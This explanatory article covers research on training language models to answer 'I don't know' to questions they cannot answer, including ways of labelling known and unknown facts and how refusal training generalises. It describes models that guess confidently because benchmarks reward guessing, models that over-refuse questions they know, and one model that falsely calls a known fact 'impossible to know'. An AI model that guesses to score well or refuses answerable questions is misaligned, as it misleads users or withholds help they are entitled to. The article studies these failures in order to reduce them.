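# Teaching language models to say "I don't know" by fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

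## Why do language models guess, and what would it mean for them to know that they don't know?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. When asked for a fact it lacks, it often gives a false one in the same confident tone as a true one. One remedy is to train the model to reply "I don't know". Researchers ask the model a large set of factual questions and note which ones it gets right. They then train it further on the same questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for those it got wrong. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 established the method.

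Developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Much of what the text contains about the world ends up in the weights. Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without a document or search engine, its parametric knowledge. A pre-trained model is still awkward to use for answering questions. As Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, it may respond to a question with an answer or with several more questions, since both follow questions in ordinary text. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they pair questions and instructions with the responses they want and continue the training on those pairs.

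Most of the research uses closed-book questions, meaning the model gets only the question. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which announces a benchmark of short factual questions, also gives results for models without browsing. Commercial assistants can often search the web, but a test with search on measures the search as well as the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

A language model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) defines hallucination as any false information that a language model outputs, which includes popular misconceptions copied from the training text. "I don't know" training aims to reduce one kind of hallucination, the guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told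 it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates suggest that nothing in the model's weights determined the answer, and the instruction not to respond in that case had no effect.

In this research, a refusal is a response in which the model says it doesn't know the answer. Chat assistants also refuse requests that their developers consider harmful, but in those cases the model may well have the information, as when it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent.

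### How fine-tuning teaches guessing

An ordinary fine-tuning set pairs every question with a correct answer, so "I don't know" is never the target. Training therefore pushes the model to answer whether or not its weights encode the fact.

Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) gives a general form of the argument. Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy a human expert, and it causes problems when the expert knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the expert looks up which county a small town is in and writes down the answer. The model never sees the lookup, so the best it can do as an imitator is to spread its probability over plausible counties, draw one, and state it as flatly as the expert did. In Gao's notation, P(x) = Σₕ P(x|h)P(h), where x is the text and h is the information that only the expert had. Sampling x from P(x) is equivalent to picking an h from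 the model's own prior and then continuing as if the model had observed it. The output doesn't show where this happens. Gao also noted the opposite error, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as if it knew less.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same case in an April 2023 lecture, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and described fine-tuning as teaching the model to read answers off it. If the training set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer correctly. But if the set includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph lacks "Solo", the model learns to answer without knowing.

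Goldberg, writing within days of the lecture, described two possible outcomes in the Han Solo case. The model may simply memorise that question and its answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise from the example. Developers want models to generalise from their training examples, but in this case the model would learn to make things up. It follows, he argued, that a small model trained on a larger model's answers will learn to make up answers when only the larger model knows the facts, and to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

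In the comments under his essay, one reader objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning (training by scores on the model's own answers). That comparison sets one training method against another, so it doesn't test whether unknown facts in particular cause hallucination. Others asked why training that changes all the weights wouldn't just teach the model the new fact. This was a good objection, and in 2023 people had little besides reasoning to answer it with. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) later provided controlled evidence that unknown facts increase hallucination once the model has trained long enough to learn them.

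Goldberg concluded that supervised training could not solve the problem, because developers don't know what the model knows. That premise seems too strong, since a developer can find out, at least roughly, by asking the model the training questions beforehand. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning*, the first widely cited recipe.

### How tests keep the habit alive

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing back further, to pre-training, and then ask why later training fails to remove it.

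Kalai and colleagues' account of pre-training concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that has learned the statistics of its training text well will give some probability to plausible dates for people it has barely read about, and most of those dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, the share of such questions a pre-trained model gets wrong is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning borrows from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it assumes a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that isn't calibrated need not hallucinate, and they give the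 example of a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and set to output "I don't know" for everything else.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero. A model that refuses whenever it is unsure will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers strictly right or wrong, with no credit for refusing. The exception, WildBench, allowed partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

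The arithmetic is indisputable, but the claim that scoring affects how models behave is an argument from incentives. The paper says only that optimising models for these benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations". A version of it appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a target of 0.5 and nine points at a target of 0.9, where a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

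### What counts as knowing

All of this assumes that we can tell what a model knows, which researchers do by testing it. A known question is one that the starting model (the model before fine-tuning) answers correctly on the study's test. An unknown question has a correct answer that the starting model fails to give. Gekhman and colleagues give examples from Google's PaLM 2-S. When asked who founded Science of Mind, the model always correctly answered Ernest Holmes. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

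A model can pass such tests by luck rather than knowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, credited to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If the model picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four.

An unanswerable question differs from an unknown one because it has no correct answer. It might ask about the diet of an invented animal, for instance, and further reading would not help. Whether a question is unknown depends on the model, and a larger model may know where Benedict is. A model can recognize some unanswerable questions by a false premise or a made-up name. But "Where is Benedict located?" has the same form as "Where is Paris located?", so to refuse the first and answer the second, a model needs some signal about its own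 knowledge, or at least about how obscure the subject is.

Researchers had been asking for some time whether models have such a signal. An early paper, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), examined whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model learned to output a probability through a small extra component, rather than to say either phrase. Given one question that the largest model usually got right and another that it didn't, it assigned the first a higher probability about 86% of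 the time, where chance would give 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned which questions are hard for everybody by comparing two models of the same design, A and B, pre-trained on different text. A's average score was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. General difficulty can't explain this reversal, since it would push both models' scores in the same direction. The gaps are only five to seven points, so the part of the signal specific to each model was real but rather weak, at least in these 2022 models.

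Once a model can refuse, each question ends in one of four ways: the model correctly answers something it knows, refuses something it doesn't know, refuses something it does know (over-refusal), or wrongly answers something it doesn't know. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, call these "knowledge quadrants" and count every wrong answer as a case of not knowing, even if the model knew the fact before fine-tuning. Their starting model, Llama-2-7b-chat, hardly ever refused, judging by a search of its responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure". Almost every question therefore got a right or wrong answer, and the training aims to turn the wrong answers into refusals while losing as few of the right ones as possible.

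### Four rates and a coin

Four numbers measure how well this works. The answer rate is the share of test questions the model attempts. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those attempts that are right. The overall correct rate is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, which equals the answer rate times the accuracy on answered questions. The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions the model answers incorrectly.

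In an invented test of 100 questions, the starting model answers 40 correctly and 60 wrongly. After fine-tuning, the model answers 34 of the 40 known questions correctly and refuses the other 6. It refuses 44 of the 60 unknown questions and gets 16 wrong. For comparison, the last column shows the average result if the starting model independently refused each question with 50% probability.

| | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Coin toss |
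|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 34 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 16 | 30 |
| Refusals | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| Overall correct rate | 40% | 34% | 20% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 60% | 16% | 30% |

Refusing by coin flip halves both the right and the wrong answers, so accuracy on answered questions stays at 40%. The same holds for any rate of random refusal. If the model keeps a fraction *k* of its *R* right answers and the same fraction of its *W* wrong ones, its accuracy is *kR*/(*kR* + *kW*), and *k* cancels. Refusals raise accuracy on answered questions only if they remove a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the invented example, they remove 44 of 60 wrong answers and 6 of 40 right ones.

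A rise in that number is therefore evidence of selective refusal, with two reservations. First, fine-tuning may also have improved the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running the starting model on only the questions that the fine-tuned model answered. Second, refusals can be selective without depending on what the model knows. A model that declined every question about small towns would probably gain accuracy even if it couldn't distinguish the towns it knew from those it didn't.

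A scoreboard can rank the same models differently depending on which of the four rates it displays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's post on the work of Kalai and colleagues, compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, refused 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on overall correct rate, but its accuracy on the questions it answered is about 24%, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

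## How is the training set built?

Researchers build the training set from the starting model's own answers. They have to estimate what the model knows from a handful of answers. Studies differ mostly in how they sort the questions into known and unknown and how they word the responses.

### Two questions from start to finish

Gekhman and colleagues took the two questions in the previous section, "Who founded Science of Mind?" and "Where is Benedict located?", from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions made from entries in the public database Wikidata. Each question therefore has an answer against which to grade PaLM 2-S's response. The answer is Ernest Holmes for the first and Hubbard County for the second.

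The version of PaLM 2-S used here was pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions, so it might not have answered a question in a usable form. Gekhman and colleagues therefore put four solved examples of the same kind before each question, a format called a few-shot prompt. For the question about Benedict, the prompt first listed four other places and their locations.

Grading means comparing the model's replies with the dataset's answers. The model's reply about Science of Mind matches, so the first question counts as known. None of its replies about Benedict match, so the second counts as unknown. In the simplest version of the method, the first training pair consists of the first question and the response "Ernest Holmes". In the second pair, "I don't know" replaces the dataset's answer, "Hubbard County", a step called relabelling.

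The fine-tuning itself is ordinary. Cheng and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y is the response, and N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. Training lowers L by raising the probability of each response token, given the question and the tokens before it. The question serves only as context and adds nothing to the loss, so the model doesn't practise writing questions. Suppose the starting model gives the first token of "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 after the question about Benedict. That token contributes −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it contributes about 0.1.

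Nothing in this formula refers to knowledge. The model receives a question and a refusal, and training strengthens whatever helps it predict the refusal. That could be an internal trace of the model's uncertainty, or just the fact that the question asks about a small town. Only the sorting of questions into known and unknown ties the refusals to the model's knowledge, so the details of the sorting test matter.

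### One answer or ten

Zhang and colleagues used the test that takes the least computation. They ran the starting model once on each training question and counted the question as known if the answer matched the label. Their training sets included 5,575 factual questions from the ParaRel collection (for example, which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of) and 2,448 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer options each.

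With four options per question, a model can often guess correctly and have the question labeled as known. OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest of the starting models, got 21% of the MMLU test questions right in the subjects it would train on, while random picking gives 25%. Practically everything this test labels as known for that model could be a lucky guess. LLaMA-13B got 41% right. If it either knows the answer or picks at random, and *k* is the share it knows, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.41, which makes *k* about 0.21. Nearly half of its "known" questions would then be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open questions, but testing a model with a single answer can also label a question as unknown when the model usually gets it right.

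Asking a question several times is a more reliable test of whether a model knows the answer than asking once. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a higher temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat at a temperature of 1.0. They counted a question as known if the share of correct answers reached a chosen knowledge threshold. Their main dataset uses a threshold of 1.0, so a question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten is labelled unknown.

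The training set contains 90% of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions, the validation set contains the other 10%, and the test set contains another 11,313 questions. The ten-out-of-ten rule classed 45% of the test questions as known to Llama-2-7b-chat. A model guessing at random among four options would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing the rule on a given question. But the rule also excludes many questions that the model usually answers correctly. If each sampled answer has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

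Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also took ten samples per TriviaQA question from Llama-2 chat models, but they counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right (a threshold of 0.1). In one of their examples, the model was asked to name the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*, and it correctly answered Gimli three times out of ten. That question counts as known under their rule but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' rule.

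Newer work often leaves out questions that the model gets right only about half the time. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) also samples ten answers, but labels a question known only if at least seven are right and unknown only if at least seven are wrong. Questions with four, five or six right answers get neither label. This makes the known and unknown examples cleaner, but the model gets no training on the questions in between, where it most needs to learn when to refuse.

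Repeated sampling exposes a guess only if the model's answers vary. A model that says "United States" whenever it is unsure of a country will be right ten times out of ten when that happens to be the answer. This may have affected some of Gekhman and colleagues' labels. PaLM 2-S reached their highest grade of knowledge on 71% of questions of the form "Which country was [E] created in?", but on only 5% of those asking where somebody was born. Countries are also easier to know than birthplaces, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using the labels alone.

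### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues built the most thorough of the early tests. They noticed that the choice of the four solved examples changed the model's answers, even when all the examples were of the same type as the question, so they wrote ten different few-shot prompts for each type. With each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole collection.

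They define P_Correct(q, a; M, T) as the probability that model M gives the correct answer *a* to question *q* at temperature T, over random choices of the solved examples. They estimate it at T = 0 as the share of greedy answers that are correct, and for T > 0 as the share of sampled answers that are correct. They use these two estimates to give each question one of four grades.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
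|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (always Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some right, some wrong | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (sometimes Punta Gorda, sometimes Belmopan; the first is right) |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (greedy answers such as film director and actor; journalist, the right answer, among the samples) |
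| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (never Hubbard County) |

In EntityQuestions, 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown to PaLM 2-S, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues relabel only the Unknown questions with "I don't know".

Tests supported the Unknown grade. If the model lacks a fact, it should still fail the question after being fine-tuned on other questions, and the fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. When fewer than ten prompts were used for grading, the fine-tuned model found the Unknown questions easier, so the extra prompts improved the labels. Another method, from Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model the correct answer and asks whether it is true. In a preliminary comparison, when this method flagged a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer many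 more of them than of those graded Unknown.

The WeaklyKnown grade is less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact, but one right answer in 160 samples is weak evidence of that. Suppose a model has no information about Scott McGrew but answers "journalist" 2% of the time when asked about anyone's job. The chance of at least one correct answer in 160 samples is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. For questions with only a few dozen plausible answers, some facts were probably graded WeaklyKnown because of lucky guesses.

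All of these tests measure how a model responds to a particular prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed, so they refer to questions a model can answer and avoid claims about the knowledge inside it. Two papers address this problem. *KScope* (2025) generates several paraphrases of each question and collects answers across them. *HACK* (2025) checks whether the labels stay the same when the number of samples, the temperature, the maximum answer length or the prompt changes, including a prompt with no solved examples. It also adds one greedy answer to the samples, in case random variation hides the model's most likely answer.

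### How many samples are enough?

At 170 runs per question, labelling can take more compute than the fine-tuning. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this compute is necessary. They tested five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to gpt-oss-120B, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English. They sampled eight answers per question and used three labels: known if at least 75% were right, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise.

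A single sample was nearly as good as eight for finding unknown questions. When the one answer was wrong, the full test also labeled the question unknown 91% to 97% of the time. Distinguishing known questions from weak ones took at least four samples. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated the test with fresh samples, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, compared with only 59.6% of the weak ones. They recommend taking one sample for every question and taking more only for questions that the first sample doesn't flag as unknown. This reduces the compute needed by a factor of two or three for models that reason before answering, and by more for some others. They also label questions from the model's internal activations, without generating any answers.

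These facts were obscure, however, and each model failed on 67% to 93% of them, depending on the language. Labeling every question unknown would therefore have been right most of the time. One wrong answer is weaker evidence that a fact is unknown on a collection like TriviaQA, where about half of the questions counted as known even for a 2023 model under a strict rule.

One model's list of unknown questions might be good enough for finding obscure facts to relabel when training another model, but the list of questions to answer has to come from the model that will be trained. In the same measurements, one model's list picked out questions unknown to a model from a different family with a precision of 76% to 99%, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than labeling every question unknown. The known questions overlapped much less. Of the questions that at least one of two such models knew,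 both knew between 16% and 61%.

The table shows how the tests differ by applying each one to the question about the dwarf, with three of ten answers correct.

| Test | Answers per question | Rule for "known" | Label for the dwarf question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The answer is right | Depends on which answer comes up |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | At least 1 right | Known |
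| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | All 10 right | Unknown |
| *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* | 10 | At least 7 right (unknown if at least 7 wrong) | Unknown |
| Aijaz and colleagues | 8 | At least 75% right (weak from 25%) | Weak |
| Gekhman and colleagues | 170 | At least 1 right, then graded | Known, most likely MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown |

Lenient rules count a fact as known if the model can produce it at all, while strict rules require the model to produce it reliably. Since a user normally sees one answer and not ten, the strict rules seem closer to the purpose of refusal training. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of about a ninth of a point for each wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.7 to a penalty of 2.3 points. No finite penalty would justify a threshold of 1.0. In practice, raising the threshold mostly makes the trained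 model refuse more often.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test to individual claims in training responses that contain many facts. They use five questions per claim and two answers per question.

### Sorting by disagreement

A variant of the recipe, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without looking at the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how much they disagreed, using the entropy

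u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ|q) ln p(aⱼ|q)

where p(aⱼ|q) is the fraction of the ten answers to question *q* that are the answer aⱼ, and the sum runs over the different answers.

If the model names Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind nine times and somebody else once, then u = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. If it places Benedict in Louisiana four times, New Mexico three times, Washington twice and Texas once, then u = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28. (These counts are invented.) Ten identical answers give u = 0, and ten different ones give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

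Zhang and colleagues then ranked the questions by entropy and labelled the top half as uncertain. The fixed half is a crude choice, because a model that knew the answers to 90% of the questions would still get "unsure" labels on 50% of them. The sorting doesn't require the correct answers to uncertain questions, which they list as an advantage. But in their own version the training responses still contain those answers, so the method can do without them only if the response to an uncertain question is a plain refusal.

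Entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer. If it had wrongly answered Thorin Oakenshield all ten times, the entropy would be zero and the question would go in the certain half. Popular misconceptions are likely to produce this result. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) uses both accuracy and uncertainty to separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, which again requires the correct answers.

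The opposite error occurs when the model phrases the same answer in two ways. If it outputs "Paris" five times and "Paris, France" five times, a program that compares strings counts two answers and computes an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, when it should be zero. *KScope* avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them.

### When the grader is wrong

Every test that uses correct answers needs a program to decide whether an answer is correct, and simple programs make mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the dataset's, so any accepted answer is correct by the dataset's standard. They examined 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were either more or less specific than the dataset's answer. For example, if PaLM 2-S had answered that Benedict is in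 Minnesota, exact match would have rejected the answer because the dataset gives Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota.

Cheng and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the dataset's answer anywhere. They cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. It works on full-sentence responses, but it would also accept a response that lists three candidates if one is right. Aijaz and colleagues used a similar method, but they didn't count hedged answers or matches with words already in the question as correct.

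The format of a model's output can also cause grading errors. Zhang and colleagues checked only whether the first few tokens of the output contained the answer, because a pre-trained model may carry on with other text after answering. This works when a model starts with the answer, but it would mark a chat model wrong for starting with small talk, as Llama-2 did when it began its reply about the dwarf by remarking that the name was "actually a bit of a mouthful". Yang and colleagues found string comparison too unreliable for such replies, so they had ChatGPT extract a short answer from each reply and then compare it with the dataset's answer. Models that reason at length can also reach the token limit before they finish answering. When Aijaz and colleagues let Gemma-4-12B think for up to 3,000 tokens, 7% to 8% of the questions yielded too few usable answers. They excluded these questions,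 because counting unfinished answers as wrong would have treated a cut-off as a lack of knowledge.

Most of these mistakes are correct answers marked wrong. Aijaz and colleagues had two other models regrade samples of their data and found that their string matcher was wrong in 4.6% to 13.4% of cases, mostly for this reason. The problem is worse when the dataset lists only one name for an answer. Their answers came from Arabic Wikipedia, and in a pilot of 200 questions in English, the matcher counted only 6 as known to the model. After they added alternative names for the answers, it counted 30. In a refusal training set, each such mistake pairs "I don't know" with a question the model can answer.

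The effect of wrongly rejected answers depends on the rule for labeling a question unknown. Under a ten-out-of-ten rule, one rejected answer makes a question unknown. If the grader rejected 5% of right answers at random, a question that the model always got right would pass all ten checks only 60% of the time. The true loss is probably smaller because real mistakes are less random, and a grader that misjudges a name will misjudge it every time. Gekhman and colleagues' rule is much more lenient, as one accepted answer in 170 keeps a question out of the Unknown group. It mislabels a known question only if the model never uses the dataset's wording.

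### What the model should say

After sorting the questions, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing the responses. In the replacement design, known questions keep their answers and unknown questions get a refusal, as in the Benedict example. In the padding design, which they used for their main experiments, every question keeps its correct answer. A fixed question follows the answer, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for known questions or "I am unsure" for unknown ones. In this design, the response about Benedict would begin with "Hubbard County" and end with "I am unsure".

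They moved away from replacement because it discards the correct answers to all of the unknown questions, which are expensive to collect and might have taught the model something, and because it gives the user either an answer or a refusal, with no degree of confidence. With padding, the model answers first. The program then adds the fixed question and the words "I am" and measures how probable "sure" is as the next word. Combining this with the probability of the answer itself gives a score for ranking answers by trustworthiness. Whoever runs the model can then set the minimum score for showing an answer.

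With padding, the model still trains on unknown facts such as "Hubbard County", because Zhang and colleagues compute the loss on the answer as well as on the expression of certainty. Schulman and Goldberg blamed such examples for teaching models to guess. The "I am unsure" at the end may warn the user, but it comes after the guess. In training, "I am unsure" also always follows the correct answer from the dataset, whereas in use it should follow the model's own wrong answers, such as "Louisiana". The training set has no examples of this, so the model has to infer its uncertainty mainly from the question.

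Replacement avoids both problems and is closer to what people usually mean by teaching a model to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise. They used replacement on half of the training data. For each question in the other half, they computed one loss for the correct answer and one for the refusal, and trained on the smaller. This half doesn't need to be sorted into known and unknown questions, because the smaller loss corresponds to the response the model already gives a higher probability.

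Yang and colleagues' basic method gives the dwarf question the plain answer "Gimli", because three right answers in ten clear the threshold. They also tried two ways to put the counts themselves into the responses. One adds a phrase before the answer to reflect the score, such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but". The other turns the ten samples into ten training examples, three with the answer "Gimli" and seven with a refusal, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with their "I know" and "I don't know" labels. No one sets a threshold for this last method, but if the model has learned the proportions and the program takes the most probable response, as it did in Yang's evaluation, the model will refuse roughly when fewer than half of its samples were right.

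### One refusal or many

Cheng and colleagues used the same sentence for every refusal, saying that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the model isn't sure of the answer. Yang and colleagues' basic method also used a single sentence: "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." A fixed sentence is easy for a model to learn, and a program can count refusals by searching for it. The search fails when the model starts to vary the wording. This happened with one of Cheng and colleagues' later training methods, so they had to search for only part of the sentence.

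For their replacement design, Zhang and colleagues used 16 different phrases to make the refusals more diverse. They took the phrases from an earlier study of unanswerable questions, so most are about what anyone can know, such as "There is much debate", "There is no scientific evidence" and "It is impossible to know". Only a couple, such as "I'm not sure", are about what the speaker knows. The first kind makes sense when a question has no answer, but is false when the answer is known and the model just hasn't learned it. For example, when asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris.

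Varying the wording doesn't cause this problem if the phrases refer only to the model's own knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses moderate variety, with 10 refusal templates spread over 1,000 questions that the model had answered with hallucinations. Another 1,000 questions, which it had answered correctly, keep their original answers.

### Whose answer to keep

For known questions, the response can come from the dataset or from the model. Zhang and colleagues used the dataset's answer, usually a word or a short phrase. Cheng and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, used one of the model's own correct samples. The choice hardly matters for a pre-trained model that answers in a word or two, because a question counts as known when the model's answer matches the dataset's.

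The choice of training target matters more for a chat model. Llama-2-7b-chat replies in sentences, so training it on bare phrases would change its style as well as its refusals. Its own samples keep the style and contain nothing that the model couldn't already produce. But the grader checked only that the right answer appeared somewhere in the sample. A reply that correctly named Gimli but got his father or his homeland wrong would still enter the training set as a correct answer, and the model would be trained to produce every token of it, including the error.

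## Why does training on some unknown facts change the answers to others?

A model trained to say "I don't know" about the town of Benedict will also refuse questions about other towns, including many that never appeared in its training set. If the model is instead trained on the correct answers to questions it doesn't know, it gets more of the other questions wrong, including some it used to get right. These effects seem to occur because the model learns a fallback response for unfamiliar questions and because storing new facts damages old ones.

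### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed the fallback explanation. When the weights already connect a question with its answer, a small adjustment is enough to produce the target response. Nothing in PaLM 2-S's weights seems to connect Benedict with Hubbard County, so that example is hard to fit on its own. But the model can still reduce its total loss by learning what the responses to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

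P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target response to example *i*, L is the loss, and P is a single probability distribution over responses *y*. The blind guess is the distribution that gives the lowest total loss on these examples if the model ignores the questions. They hypothesize that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and defaults to it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

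In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is −ln P(sᵢ), where P(sᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the target response sᵢ. If the model can only guess blindly on the unfamiliar examples, its total loss on them is lowest when it assigns each response a probability equal to that response's share of those examples. If half of the answers are B and half are C, the best guess is 50% for each, with an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A to D would give an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

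The same arithmetic shows why a refusal is easy to learn. If every unfamiliar example has the response "I don't know", a model can bring its loss on them to zero without knowing anything about the questions. If 1,000 unfamiliar questions instead have 1,000 different answers, a model that can't match answers to questions can do no better than give each answer equal probability, for an average loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. It can reduce the loss further only by memorising the answers.

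The formula can't be literally true of open questions, because a model that ignored the question would sometimes answer "Where is Benedict located?" with the name of a film director. The fallback must depend at least on the kind of question.

### Refusals in the right places

Multiple-choice questions avoid this complication, and Kang and colleagues began with MMLU. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions, counting a question as familiar if the model gave the correct letter a probability of at least about 70% before fine-tuning. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to the familiar questions were still spread evenly across all four letters, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C.

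Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly distributed answers moved towards 25% for each letter, while the other moved towards 50% B and 50% C. Kang and colleagues plotted the results separately for each correct letter, so the preference for B and C can't have come from the answers in the test set. The familiar training questions gave no reason to prefer those letters either, so the model had learned a response specific to unfamiliar questions.

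For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers per question from the starting model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three training sets.

| Training set | Where "I don't know" appears | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Nowhere | More wrong answers |
| Sorted refusals | On all unfamiliar questions | More refusals |
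| Scattered refusals | On the same number of questions, regardless of familiarity | No change in the tendency to refuse |

Selective refusal depends on which training questions are answered with "I don't know", not just on how common that answer is. The phrase is equally common in the sorted and scattered sets, but the model trained on scattered refusals didn't refuse selectively. Like the coin toss in the first section, it removed right answers as readily as wrong ones.

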